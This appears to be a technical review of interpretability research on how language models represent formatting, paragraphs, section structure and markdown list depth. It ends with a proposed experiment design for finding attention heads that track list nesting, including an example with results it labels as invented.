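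Most of the 100 highest-scoring features were in layers 1 to 3, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that models encode formatting early. But they searched only layers 0 to 9, because the autoencoders could not reconstruct later layers well. Features that combine formatting with content or nesting might appear in the layers they left out.

The method locates formatting in the residual stream, not in heads. A feature found after layer 2 could come from the token embeddings, an MLP or any head up to that point. It could also respond only to the markup characters, which are missing from the plain version. Comparing activations only at the words both versions share would show whether markdown changes how the model processes those words.

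More specific features seem to exist. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) explores features from the MLPs of SmolLM2, a small open model. Some have labels such as list markers, bullets or sentence ends. A language model wrote these labels from up to 16 examples per feature, and the study did not test whether changing the features changes the model's output. The labels describe the markers, not the depth or index of an item.

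Formatting that changes a reward model's scores may make little difference to how well a language model predicts text. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) compares boundaries written as markdown headings with the same boundaries written as bare lines, at 169 places in 21 works. The notation had almost no effect on how much information the models gained from distant text, whereas deleting the line made the text harder to predict. The comparison measures only predictions, which could be nearly the same even if the heads process the two versions differently.

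### Context stored at punctuation marks

If a model tracks its place in a list, it may store that information at punctuation marks or line breaks rather than ordinary words. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token.

They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one vector, *e*ᵢ, and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier words from it. The score for token *i* is the reconstruction loss:

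$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

A low score means the token's vectors contain a lot of information about the text before it. In Wikipedia passages, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores, and nouns had some of the highest. The pattern held in every model tested, from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

The researchers also deleted punctuation from two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong requires a model to combine facts scattered through a long text, here up to 4,000 tokens.

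| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, no punctuation | BABILong, original | BABILong, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 37.3% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 38.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 33.3% |

The larger losses on BABILong fit the idea that punctuation helps models keep track of a long context. But deleting punctuation also removes the boundaries between sentences and makes the text unlike most training data, which could lower accuracy even if the punctuation tokens stored no information about the context. Leaving the punctuation in place and blocking attention to it would be a better test.

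These results make bullets and newlines reasonable places to look for nesting information, but the reconstruction score doesn't show whether a token contains the depth. Depth is a single small number, so a bullet could store it exactly even if most of the earlier words couldn't be recovered.

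## Paragraphs, sections and headings

Sections nest much as lists do, but over longer distances. In markdown, the number of hash signs in front of a heading gives its level, so a model can get the level from that line. The paragraphs under the heading have no such mark. To place a paragraph in the right subsection, a model has to carry information forward from the heading, perhaps over hundreds of tokens. A section has no closing mark either, and ends only when a heading of the same or a higher level appears.

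Researchers have found information about sections and paragraphs in the activations of several models. In one experiment, changing only the paragraph number given to a model changed its attention. But none of this work shows that a single head in a standard language model tracks sections or paragraphs.

### Documents as trees

Buchmann, Eichler and colleagues (2024), in *Document Structure in Long-Document Transformers*, treat a document as a graph in which every heading and paragraph is a node. One kind of edge links a node to its parent, and another links it to the next node in reading order. A very short research paper might have this tree:

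```
Methods
    Participants
        "We recruited forty adults."
    Analysis
        "We compared the two groups."
Results
    "The groups did not differ."
```

The sentence about recruitment has "Participants" as its parent and "Methods" as a more distant ancestor.

The researchers used probes to look for this structure in the encoders of LED and LongT5, two long-document models with 162 and 220 million parameters. This is an early result on older models, both from 2022 or before. In their encoders, a token can attend to both earlier and later text, unlike in GPT-2 or Llama.

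Buchmann and colleagues trained linear probes for seven tasks on 2,499 research papers. They compared each model with two controls. In one, the model read each node without the rest of the paper. In the other, all the weights except the embeddings were random. The table shows the accuracies in percent.

| What the probe decides | LED | LED, node alone | LED, random | LongT5 | LongT5, node alone | LongT5, random |
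|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the node a section heading, subsection heading or paragraph? | 94.0 | 92.8 | 88.2 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| Is it first, last or in between under its parent? | 86.1 | 65.5 | 56.4 | 92.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| How deep is it in the tree? | 84.1 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 87.9 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Is one node the parent of the other? | 85.7 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| Is one node an ancestor of the other? | 89.5 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 89.4 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
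| Do two nodes have the same parent? | 64.9 | 60.3 | 58.4 | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| How many steps apart are two nodes in the tree? | 41.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 43.0 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

The clearest result is for a node's place under its parent. Including the rest of the document raised accuracy by 21 points in LED and 31 in LongT5, so the encoders must have combined information from several nodes. Depth is closer to list nesting, but context raised accuracy on depth by only 1.7 points in LED and 9 in LongT5. Almost every node in the data was at one of three depths, and a node's own words and length often reveal which one, since a heading that reads "Introduction", for example, is rarely a subsection.

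The parent-child task sounds like a direct test of whether the model links a paragraph to its heading. In the example, the probe should accept "Participants" as the parent of the sentence about recruitment and reject "Analysis". However, a linear probe can't do this reliably. It gives each pair a score that is the sum of one number for the heading and one for the paragraph. Call the two headings *P* and *A*, and their paragraphs *p* and *a*:

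$$\big[f(P)+g(p)\big]+\big[f(A)+g(a)\big]=\big[f(P)+g(a)\big]+\big[f(A)+g(p)\big]$$

The left side adds the scores of the two true pairs and the right side those of the two false pairs. The totals are equal, so if both true pairs score above the probe's threshold, at least one false pair does too. The probe probably reaches 86 percent because many false pairs are easy to reject. For instance, a paragraph can never be a parent, so the probe can reject any pair with a paragraph as the parent.

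This would explain why the full document adds only about one to two points on the parent-child task. It may also explain the low accuracy in predicting whether two nodes have the same parent, which surprised Buchmann and colleagues. The encoders may contain more information about these relations than a linear probe can extract.

### Adding the structure to the input

The researchers then gave the models the structure directly. They encoded each node's type or depth by putting a special token in front of the node, adding a vector to the embedding of each of its tokens, or both.

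When the input included node depth, the depth probe was, unsurprisingly, almost perfect. LED's accuracy also rose from 86.1 to as much as 96.3 percent on a node's position under its parent, and from 41.5 to 55.9 percent on the number of steps between two nodes. The parent-child probe gained only about 3 points.

The additions also helped with some practical tasks. When LongT5 had to find the passages in a clinical trial report that support a conclusion, they raised its F1 score from 70.4 to 77.2 in the best setting. A plain separator between nodes, which doesn't encode type or depth, already raised it to 75.9, so most of the gain came from marking the boundaries. When LED answered questions about research papers, its F1 score rose from 36.8 to 39.1 with the additions and to 37.4 with the separator, so type and depth did help there.

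Across settings, LED also tended to answer questions better when the probes for parents and ancestors were more accurate. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that the better representation of structure caused the improvement. But accurate probes don't show that the model uses that representation, and adding structure to the input could have improved both scores independently.

### Place in the text and place in the sentence

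In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) fitted separate linear probes for a token's position in the whole text, the number of its segment, and how far through the segment it is. A segment ends at a newline or sentence-ending punctuation, so the probes don't distinguish paragraphs from sentences.

They trained four small encoders, each with six layers and six heads per layer. The first uses RoPE, which rotates queries and keys and is also used in Pythia. The second adds a learned bias to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens. The third adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token embeddings.

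The fourth keeps 48 channels for absolute position separate from 720 channels for meaning. Each attention score is the sum of a position term, a meaning term and a distance bias. The two sets of channels can exchange information directly only in the MLPs.

The table shows the R² of the probes on 512-token texts after the third layer and after the last layer. The position channels have no value for the last layer because training leaves them unused there.

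| Model | Position in the text | Segment number | Place within the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.32, 0.06 | 0.30, 0.06 | 0.73, 0.50 |
| Distance bias | 0.46, 0.22 | 0.40, 0.23 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| Absolute position | 0.97, 0.24 | 0.93, 0.23 | 0.80, 0.46 |
| Separate channels: position | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Separate channels: meaning | 0.35, 0.18 | 0.35, 0.18 | 0.76, 0.58 |

Lequeu and colleagues take the high values for segment number as evidence that absolute position turns into a representation of document structure. The probe alone is weak support for this, because segment numbers rise steadily through a text. In every row, the value for segment number is within 0.06 of the value for position, so the probe may be picking up little more than position. One could separate the two by comparing tokens at position 200 in two texts, one with five sentences before that point and the other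 with twelve.

Their plots of the position channels give better evidence, with tokens from the same sentence forming clusters that grow more distinct from layer to layer. When the researchers trained a version whose MLPs could not mix meaning with position, the clusters did not appear. This makes sense, since information about where the punctuation is must somehow reach the position channels.

A token's place within its segment is encoded in the meaning channels and is almost absent from the position channels. Even the RoPE model represents this place fairly well, although it retains little about which segment the token is in. The place within the segment resembles the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also restarts at a boundary.

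These values may not carry over to models that generate text from left to right. The place within a segment is a fraction of the segment's full length, which is available to an encoder but not to a left-to-right model partway through it. However, a left-to-right model can infer absolute position from how much text each token can attend to. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders partly to exclude this cue, so a left-to-right model with RoPE might encode position more accurately than their RoPE model does.

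In the model with absolute positions, the R² for position in the text was 0.82 after the fifth layer but fell to 0.24 after the sixth and last. When the researchers trained a model with separate channels to predict masked words from all of its channels, its position channels also lost much of this information at the end. Training to predict words apparently removes much of the position information, so a probe of the last layer alone would miss information that earlier layers had.

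### Changing the paragraph number and nothing else

Moving a paragraph break in ordinary text adds or removes a newline, which can affect attention by itself. Xiang (2026), in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, avoided this by giving small models three numbers for each token: the paragraph's position in the document, the sentence's position in the paragraph, and the token's position in the sentence. Each number rotates its own group of channels in the queries and keys. Xiang could then change the paragraph number and leave every token in place.

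The models have eight layers of eight heads. Xiang trained them separately on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), web pages (OpenWebText) and Python files, using three random starting points for each. In Python, a paragraph is a block of code between blank lines, and a sentence is a line.

In one example, Xiang used the text "This is what I love. You are the reason." When he gave the second sentence a new paragraph number, the attention from "You" back to the first sentence, corrected for distance, fell by a factor of about 22. This change doesn't affect models that don't take paragraph numbers as input.

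In the main experiment, Xiang made two kinds of change in many documents. A false split introduced a new paragraph number inside a real paragraph, and a false merge gave two real paragraphs the same number. Xiang measured the resulting attention on a scale where 0 is the usual level between tokens in the same paragraph and 1 is the usual level across a real paragraph boundary.

| Corpus | Change after a false split | Level reached | Change after a false merge | Level reached |
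|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | +0.84 | 1.06 | −1.30 | −0.30 |
| OpenWebText | +0.91 | 1.07 | −1.30 | −0.30 |
| Python code | +3.37 | 1.52 | −3.77 | −2.77 |

A false split had about the same effect as a real boundary in the two prose corpora and a larger effect in code. A false merge removed the effect of a real boundary and took attention past the level for a single paragraph. Xiang describes merging as compressing attention and splitting as dilating it, which is hard to reconcile with the example, where a split made attention fall. The scale depends on the gap between the two baselines in each corpus, so the changes for code aren't three or four times as large in absolute terms.

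Xiang also tested whether the models use the paragraph number's value or only need something in that slot. Replacing the true numbers with ones that treat all paragraphs as equally long raised the prediction loss by 0.06 to 0.10 nats per token. Random numbers raised it by 0.10 to 0.26, and one constant number by 0.30 to 0.35. These models therefore relied on the true numbers. But models trained with ordinary RoPE and no paragraph number predicted the text about equally well, so the number isn't necessary for good predictions.

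### Random paragraphs also reduce attention

The most important control is a model with the same architecture that received random paragraph labels. The labels changed as often as real paragraphs do, but Xiang drew new ones at every training step, so the model couldn't learn anything about paragraphs from them.

Xiang compared the models by measuring how much lower the logarithm of attention is between tokens in different paragraphs than between tokens in the same paragraph at exactly the same distance. In an earlier version of the analysis, Xiang grouped distances into wide ranges instead and found *more* attention across paragraph boundaries in WikiText-2, because the pairs from different paragraphs were farther apart on average (184.5 tokens, compared with 167.0).

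Xiang then fitted a curve to show how these differences change as the number of paragraphs between the tokens increases. The depth of compression is the lowest point of the curve. The last column converts this depth into the share of attention that remains.

| Corpus | Depth with true paragraph numbers | 95% interval | Attention that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | −0.772 | −0.812 to −0.742 | 46% |
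| WikiText-2 | −0.481 | −0.532 to −0.422 | 62% |
| OpenWebText | −0.305 | −0.367 to −0.249 | 74% |

Random labels also reduced attention between tokens with different labels in all three corpora, so a reduction at a boundary does not show that a model has learned about paragraphs. Only the size of the reduction distinguishes true paragraph numbers from random labels, and it was clearly larger for the true numbers in only two of the corpora.

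The rotation may explain part of this. If a query and a key point in similar directions in the paragraph channels, their dot product is highest when both tokens have the same paragraph number, because different numbers turn them by different angles. The model would have to learn to ignore those channels to avoid the effect.

The result comes from a single-author preprint by Xiang, who acknowledges that with three starting points, the runs would have a one-in-eight chance of agreeing perfectly by coincidence. Xiang also compared several properties of the corpora, such as paragraph length and how quickly the vocabulary changes, but none fully explained why the depth differs between corpora.

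### From whole models to single heads

Xiang averaged attention over all 64 heads before measuring anything, which hides differences between heads. Suppose that every head gives an earlier token 1 percent of its attention. If a paragraph boundary halves this in all 64 heads, the average falls to 0.5 percent. The average also falls to 0.5 percent if the boundary reduces it to zero in 32 heads and leaves the others unchanged. In both cases the logarithm of the average falls by 0.69, close to the depth for Python code. But only in the second case would the model have specialized heads, with half of them responding to paragraphs.

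Lequeu and colleagues examined each of the 36 heads in the encoder with separate channels. For each head, they removed one of the three contributions to the attention scores and measured how much the attention pattern changed. Nine heads specialized in matching meaning, absolute position strongly affected the rest, and none relied mainly on the distance bias. In an example text, the position scores of some heads in the last layer formed blocks that matched sentences and paragraphs.

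These heads are good candidates for tracking structure, but a strong effect of position doesn't show that they do, because a head that always attends to the beginning of the text would also depend on position. The method also requires an architecture that scores position and meaning separately. A standard model represents both in the same channels, so it has no separate position score to remove.

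The only direct evidence on a standard left-to-right design comes from a probe that Xiang fitted to the models without a paragraph number. The probe predicted whether a token and the one before it belong to the same paragraph. Its balanced accuracy was 0.60 to 0.69 in the layers reported (guessing gives 0.5). After the last layer, the same probe reached 0.85 to 0.95 in models with true paragraph numbers and 0.80 to 0.91 in models trained with random labels.

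The standard models therefore contained some information about paragraph boundaries, though a linear probe could recover much less of it. The probe read the residual stream, so the result doesn't identify particular heads. The probe also covered only neighboring tokens, so it tested whether the models detect a new paragraph, not whether they track which paragraph or section a token belongs to.

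## Testing whether a head tracks markdown list depth

No published study seems to have measured whether individual attention heads track list depth in markdown or HTML. The closest finding is a brief remark in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for browsing attention heads on ordinary text. The paper mentions heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match the first item of one list with the first item of another. These heads respond to an item's position in its list rather than its depth, and the paper gives no figures for them.

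Other findings concern markup in general. Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features inside open models, includes a feature from GPT-2's attention output labeled "markup and formatting elements in the text". One head has a weight of 0.37 in this feature, another has 0.17, and the other ten each have less than 0.1. Neuronpedia also has a feature for "list formatting markers" in Gemma 3, active on about 4 percent of tokens. Neither label distinguishes shallow lists from deep ones. *HoT* (2025), which has models wrap key facts in XML tags, found that in the last layer of Llama 3.1 models, the tags received much more attention than the facts inside them. This result averages over all the layer's heads and doesn't involve nesting.

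Any open-weight model allows a direct test. Llama-3.1-8B would be suitable because it uses the GPT-4 tokenizer pattern. It has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

### Spaces can stand in for depth

Markdown shows an item's depth as spaces in front of its bullet. A probe that predicts depth from a head's output at the bullet may therefore be reading only the spaces. To see where depth has to come from earlier text, take a list whose last line is "stamp", indented by four spaces:

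| Token in the last line | What the token itself reveals |
|---|---|
| ␣␣␣ | nearly all of the indentation |
| ␣- | that the marker follows at least one space |
| ␣stamp | nothing about depth |
| ⏎ | nothing about depth |

The last word and the newline are better places to test, since the same two tokens can occur at any depth. The newline matters most because the model has to predict the next line's indentation there. Newlines are also worth testing because, in the small model studied by Bushnaq and colleagues, one attention-output subcomponent is active on chat messages and responds most strongly at their line breaks.

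A head at the newline can attend three tokens back and copy the spaces, so correct indentation doesn't show that the head tracks list depth. The experiment needs texts whose last lines are identical but whose list depths differ.

### Two lists that differ in one token

Here is such a pair:

```
- candle
  - river
    - glove
    - stamp
```

```
- candle
    - river
    - glove
    - stamp
```

"Stamp" is at depth 3 in the first list and depth 2 in the second. Both lists are valid under CommonMark, which allows a sublist under a hyphen bullet to be indented two to five spaces.

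Each list has 15 tokens if every piece has its own vocabulary entry. The lists differ only in the fourth token, which is a single space in the first list and a run of three spaces in the second. In both lists, the remaining space merges with the hyphen. The words, the number of markers, the token positions and the last two lines are the same, so a head that reads the current indentation or counts bullets gives the same output for both.

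The parent also changes, from "river" to "candle". If a head attends to the parent's line, changing that one token should move its attention from the "river" line to the "candle" line.

One pair of lists isn't enough, because a head could be detecting only the different token. The line with "river" is also two characters longer in the second list, and a head that measures line width might respond to that. Luger and colleagues re-examined one such head in Haiku, which measures width by attending from one newline to the previous one.

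### The full set of prompts

Varying the indentation per level separates depth from spaces less well than one might expect. This table shows how many spaces come before an item:

| | 2 per level | 3 per level | 4 per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Depth 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Depth 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Only four and six spaces occur at two different depths. If all nine combinations are equally common, a classifier that uses only the number of spaces still gets seven of the nine right, or 78 percent. The fairest test uses pairs with the same final indentation, where that classifier would score 50 percent.

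Even these pairs leave another cue. In a regular list with *w* spaces per level, an item at depth *d* has an indentation of

$$s=w\,(d-1).$$

When the number of leading spaces *s* is fixed, the deeper item always belongs to the list with the smaller indent width *w*, so a head could pass the test by detecting indent width instead of depth. Irregular lists remove this cue. In a list with levels at 0, 2, 4 and 6 spaces, the last item is at depth 4, while in one with levels at 0, 2 and 6 it is at depth 3. Both lists are valid and start with a step of two spaces. Irregular lists are probably rarer in training data, so their results belong in a separate column.

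The other features should vary independently of depth:

| What varies | Values | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | hyphen, asterisk, number | a response to one symbol |
| Items so far | 4 to 12 | counting markers |
| Text before the list | 0 to 200 tokens | token position, and averages that shrink as text gets longer |
| Finished sublists | 0 to 3 | attending to the latest marker |
| Words | unrelated nouns of different lengths | meaning and line length |

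Numbered lists need at least three spaces of indentation per level, because "1." is wider than a hyphen. Items should end in a letter, since the GPT-4 tokenizer's pattern merges a newline with any punctuation directly before it.

Finished sublists are especially important in a test of whether a head tracks list depth. The LessWrong post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* describes a head that seemed to follow parentheses. In `A (B (C) D`, it attended more to the second opening parenthesis, which was already closed, than to the first, which was still open, because it was following the latest one. A list without finished sublists might not reveal similar behavior in a head that seems to track depth.

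Using unrelated nouns as list items matters because heads also respond to categories. Luger and colleagues tested one head in Haiku on sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the cities was in another country. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. In a shopping list, a head like that might respond to "fruit" and "apple" regardless of indentation.

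Each nested list also gets two twins with the same words. The flattened twin has a depth of 1 throughout. CommonMark allows up to three spaces before an outer marker, so a two-level list can keep its last line unchanged:

```
  - candle
  - river
  - glove
```

Here the extra spaces before "candle" make "river" and "glove" its siblings instead of its children. This flattened twin is one token longer, which a slightly shorter introduction can offset. Flattening a deeper list requires removing its indentation. The prose twin puts the same nouns into a sentence and ends in a newline. Comparing the original list with the prose twin shows whether a head responds to lists at all, while comparing it with the flattened twin shows whether the head responds to nesting.

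### Measuring behavior, attention and content

The model's own predictions come first. At the final newline, the researcher calculates the probability that the next line will be an item with *s* spaces:

$$P(s)=P(\text{space token})\times P(\text{marker}\mid\text{space token}).$$

The second factor is necessary because an indented line can also continue the text of the previous item. For an outer item there is no space token, so P(0) is just the probability of a bare marker. Adding up the options gives the probability of a deeper, equal or shallower item, and two log odds summarize them:

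$$\ell_{\text{in}}=\ln\frac{P_{\text{deeper}}}{P_{\text{equal}}},\qquad \ell_{\text{out}}=\ln\frac{P_{\text{shallower}}}{P_{\text{equal}}}.$$

In the candle pair, the ratio of P(2) to P(0) is even more informative, because an indent of two spaces matches "river" in the first list but no item in the second. If the ratio is nearly the same for both lists, the model is probably only repeating the last line's indentation, and there is little reason to look for a head that tracks depth.

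For attention, the measure is how far a head's weight moves with the parent:

$$\Delta=(a_{\text{river}}-a_{\text{candle}})_{\text{depth 3}}-(a_{\text{river}}-a_{\text{candle}})_{\text{depth 2}}$$

Here *a* is the total attention weight on a line, including its spaces, marker, word and newline. It covers the whole line because a model may store information at any of these tokens. Luger and colleagues traced a case in which a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia to that position, but someone looking only at the words would have taken the attention for noise.

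The third measure is whether a linear probe on each head's output, at the last word and at the newline, can pick the deeper list in each pair. The prompts should contain equal numbers of each depth. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) labeled tokens in Python code by their bracket count. Only 7 of 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 chunks, and overall accuracy differed by up to 0.55 from balanced accuracy, which gives each value equal weight.

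Jiang also points out that bracket depth is easy to read from any representation that contains the counts of opening and closing brackets. This method doesn't work for markdown lists, because they have no closing markers to count.

### Baselines for the probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, then trained a second probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorizing them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

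They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe was no better at the real task but much better at memorizing, which is a good reason to use linear probes on the heads.

A control task that gives each word a random label is a poor match for list depth, because the same noun should appear at every depth. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects more broadly that the best model for such a task is a pure memorizer, and that the task may look nothing like natural language.

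*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls that are easier to adapt. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's reasoning recovers the right answer, which happens more often with earlier states. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases in the main text.

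For lists, indentation replaces position. The first control then measures how well a probe can recognize how far a line is indented. The second control keeps the mix of depths at each amount of indentation but breaks the link between depth and the head's output. A probe that outperforms the second control must be using information in the output other than the current line's indentation.

The test needs two more baselines. One is a classifier that receives the indentation, marker, item count and token position but no activations. The other is the same set of probes on a model with random weights, since probes could read bracket depth from Pythia-1B before the model was trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons and suggests variants, such as resetting only one block of the network or using a partly trained version.

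### Correcting for 1,024 heads

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that some activations in a language model with random weights correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive, in a test on 300 review sentences. The title refers to a similar result from a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and an analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional situations.

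With 1,024 heads and a 5 percent threshold, about

$$1{,}024\times 0.05\approx 51$$

heads will pass even if none of them contains any information about depth. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. On 200 test pairs, a head then has to pick the deeper list about 64 percent of the time instead of 56 percent.

Researchers who want to miss fewer heads can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

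$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{1{,}024}\times 0.05.$$

The first *k* heads pass. For *k* = 12, the limit is about 0.0006. This procedure controls the expected share of false discoveries among the heads that pass, whereas Bonferroni controls the chance of even one false discovery.

A permutation test repeatedly swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs and recalculates the score. With *N* repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*N* + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold requires at least 20,479 repetitions.

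Any heads that pass should be tested again on a second set of prompts with new words, new list shapes and an indentation pattern absent from the first. This second test doesn't replace the correction for multiple comparisons, because if 51 heads passed the first test by chance, two or three would pass again at a 5 percent threshold.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove confounds either. On badly designed prompts, hundreds of heads might pass any threshold because they carry information about indentation rather than list depth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that false positives are harder to catch when an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

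### Intervening on the candidates

For each remaining head, the researcher blocks attention from the final newline to the parent's line. As a control, the researcher separately blocks attention from that newline to another line that receives a similar weight. If the model uses the head to locate the parent, only blocking attention to the parent's line should shift the odds of returning to the parent's level.

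Next, the researcher patches the head's output at the newline from one list into the other. The effect is the share of the original difference that moves with it:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{receiving}}}{\ell_{\text{source}}-\ell_{\text{receiving}}},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{P(2)}{P(0)}$$

A high share could still come from simple copying. The first list in the candle pair contains a line with two spaces, so a head that promotes any indentation it has seen would raise P(2) without representing depth. Patching between lists with different steps can settle this. The source is the first candle list, which ends at depth 3 with four spaces. This is the receiving list, with three spaces per level:

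```
- candle
   - river
      - glove
   - stamp
```

The list ends at depth 2 but already has an item at depth 3. If the head's output encodes depth, patching should make the model favor six spaces, which is depth 3 in this list. If the output encodes the source's indentation, the model should favor four spaces.

The researcher should then ablate heads in groups as well as singly, since single ablations understated shared roles in the Pythia-1B experiments by Ji and colleagues. Random groups of heads from the same layers provide the comparison. For mean ablation, the researcher should average activations over lists that differ only in depth. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes a similar approach in a GPT-2 experiment on names, which averaged activations over prompts with random names in place of the relevant one.

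Deleting the direction that a probe uses for depth gives results that are hard to interpret. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) deleted this direction in models trained on counting tasks. Accuracy fell to almost zero, and Singh concluded that the models need the depth representation. Sharma and colleagues saw no drop in bracket models and concluded the opposite about them.

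Jiang shows that neither inference is safe. After Jiang deleted the direction from a small bracket transformer, a new probe trained on what remained still had an accuracy of 1.000, so the information was still there. A better test deletes one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, these deletions lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while random deletions lowered it by less than 0.03. Depth information could still remain in a form that no linear probe can read.

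The last intervention tests how the model resumes an outer list's numbering after a sublist, using a case where the correct next number is "3" but continuing the sublist would give "4". If a candidate head helps select the outer level, blocking its attention to the outer markers should lower the odds of "3" relative to "4".

Candidate heads also need to be tested on ordinary text. The Haiku head that measures line width also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, though for years it attends strongly only from 1000 to 1986. Prompts about line breaks alone would not have revealed this. Luger and colleagues have released their browsing tool, with a demonstration on all heads of Gemma 3 1B.

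### An invented head

All the results in this example are invented. Suppose that head H has passed the statistical tests, and that the researcher measures the following at the final newline of the candle pair:

| | Depth 3 list | Depth 2 list |
|---|---|---|
| P(2), an item with two spaces | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| P(0), an item at the outer level | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| ln P(2)/P(0) | 0.69 | −3.26 |
| H's attention to the "river" line | 0.30 | 0.07 |
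| H's attention to the "candle" line | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The model distinguishes the two lists, since the log ratio differs by 3.95. H's attention follows the parent:

$$\Delta=(0.30-0.08)-(0.07-0.28)=0.43.$$

A probe on H's output picks the deeper list in 151 of 200 new pairs (75.5 percent), compared with 53 percent for the same head with random weights. Copying H's output from the depth 3 list into the other raises the log ratio from −3.26 to −2.07, which is 1.19 of the 3.95 difference, or 30 percent.

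So far, H might still be copying spaces. The patch into the list with three spaces per level gives one of two results:

| Next item's indentation | Before patching | If H carries depth | If H carries spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 spaces, the current level | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 4 spaces, as in the source | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 6 spaces, depth 3 in this list | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Suppose the result matches the middle column, where ablating H alone changes the log ratio by only 5 percent, but ablating it with three similar heads changes it by 60 percent. H then carries information about list depth, but so do the similar heads, so it would be wrong to call H *the* head that tracks it.

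### What different results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the same indentation for both lists in a pair | It follows the last line's spaces and isn't using depth on these prompts |
| A probe works at bullets but is at chance on pairs with equal indentation | The head carries spaces |
| A probe works equally well with random weights | The architecture makes depth readable, and training added little |
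| A head responds equally to nested and flattened lists, but not to prose | It detects lists |
| Attention follows the parent, but the output doesn't separate depths | The head finds the parent and may copy something else, such as its marker |
| The probe succeeds, but patching and group ablation have no effect | The information is present, and the model probably doesn't use this copy of it |
| One ablation has no effect, but a group ablation has a large one | Several heads share the role or back each other up |
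| Flattening a head's attention improves the predictions | The head works against the correct rule, as Li and colleagues found for some heads in bracket models |
| Patching makes the model write the source's number of spaces | The head carries indentation |
| Patching makes the model move to the source's depth in the receiving list's own spacing | The head carries depth, and the model uses it |
| No head passes, but the model handles the pairs correctly | Many heads or the MLPs share the work, or the information is at other positions |
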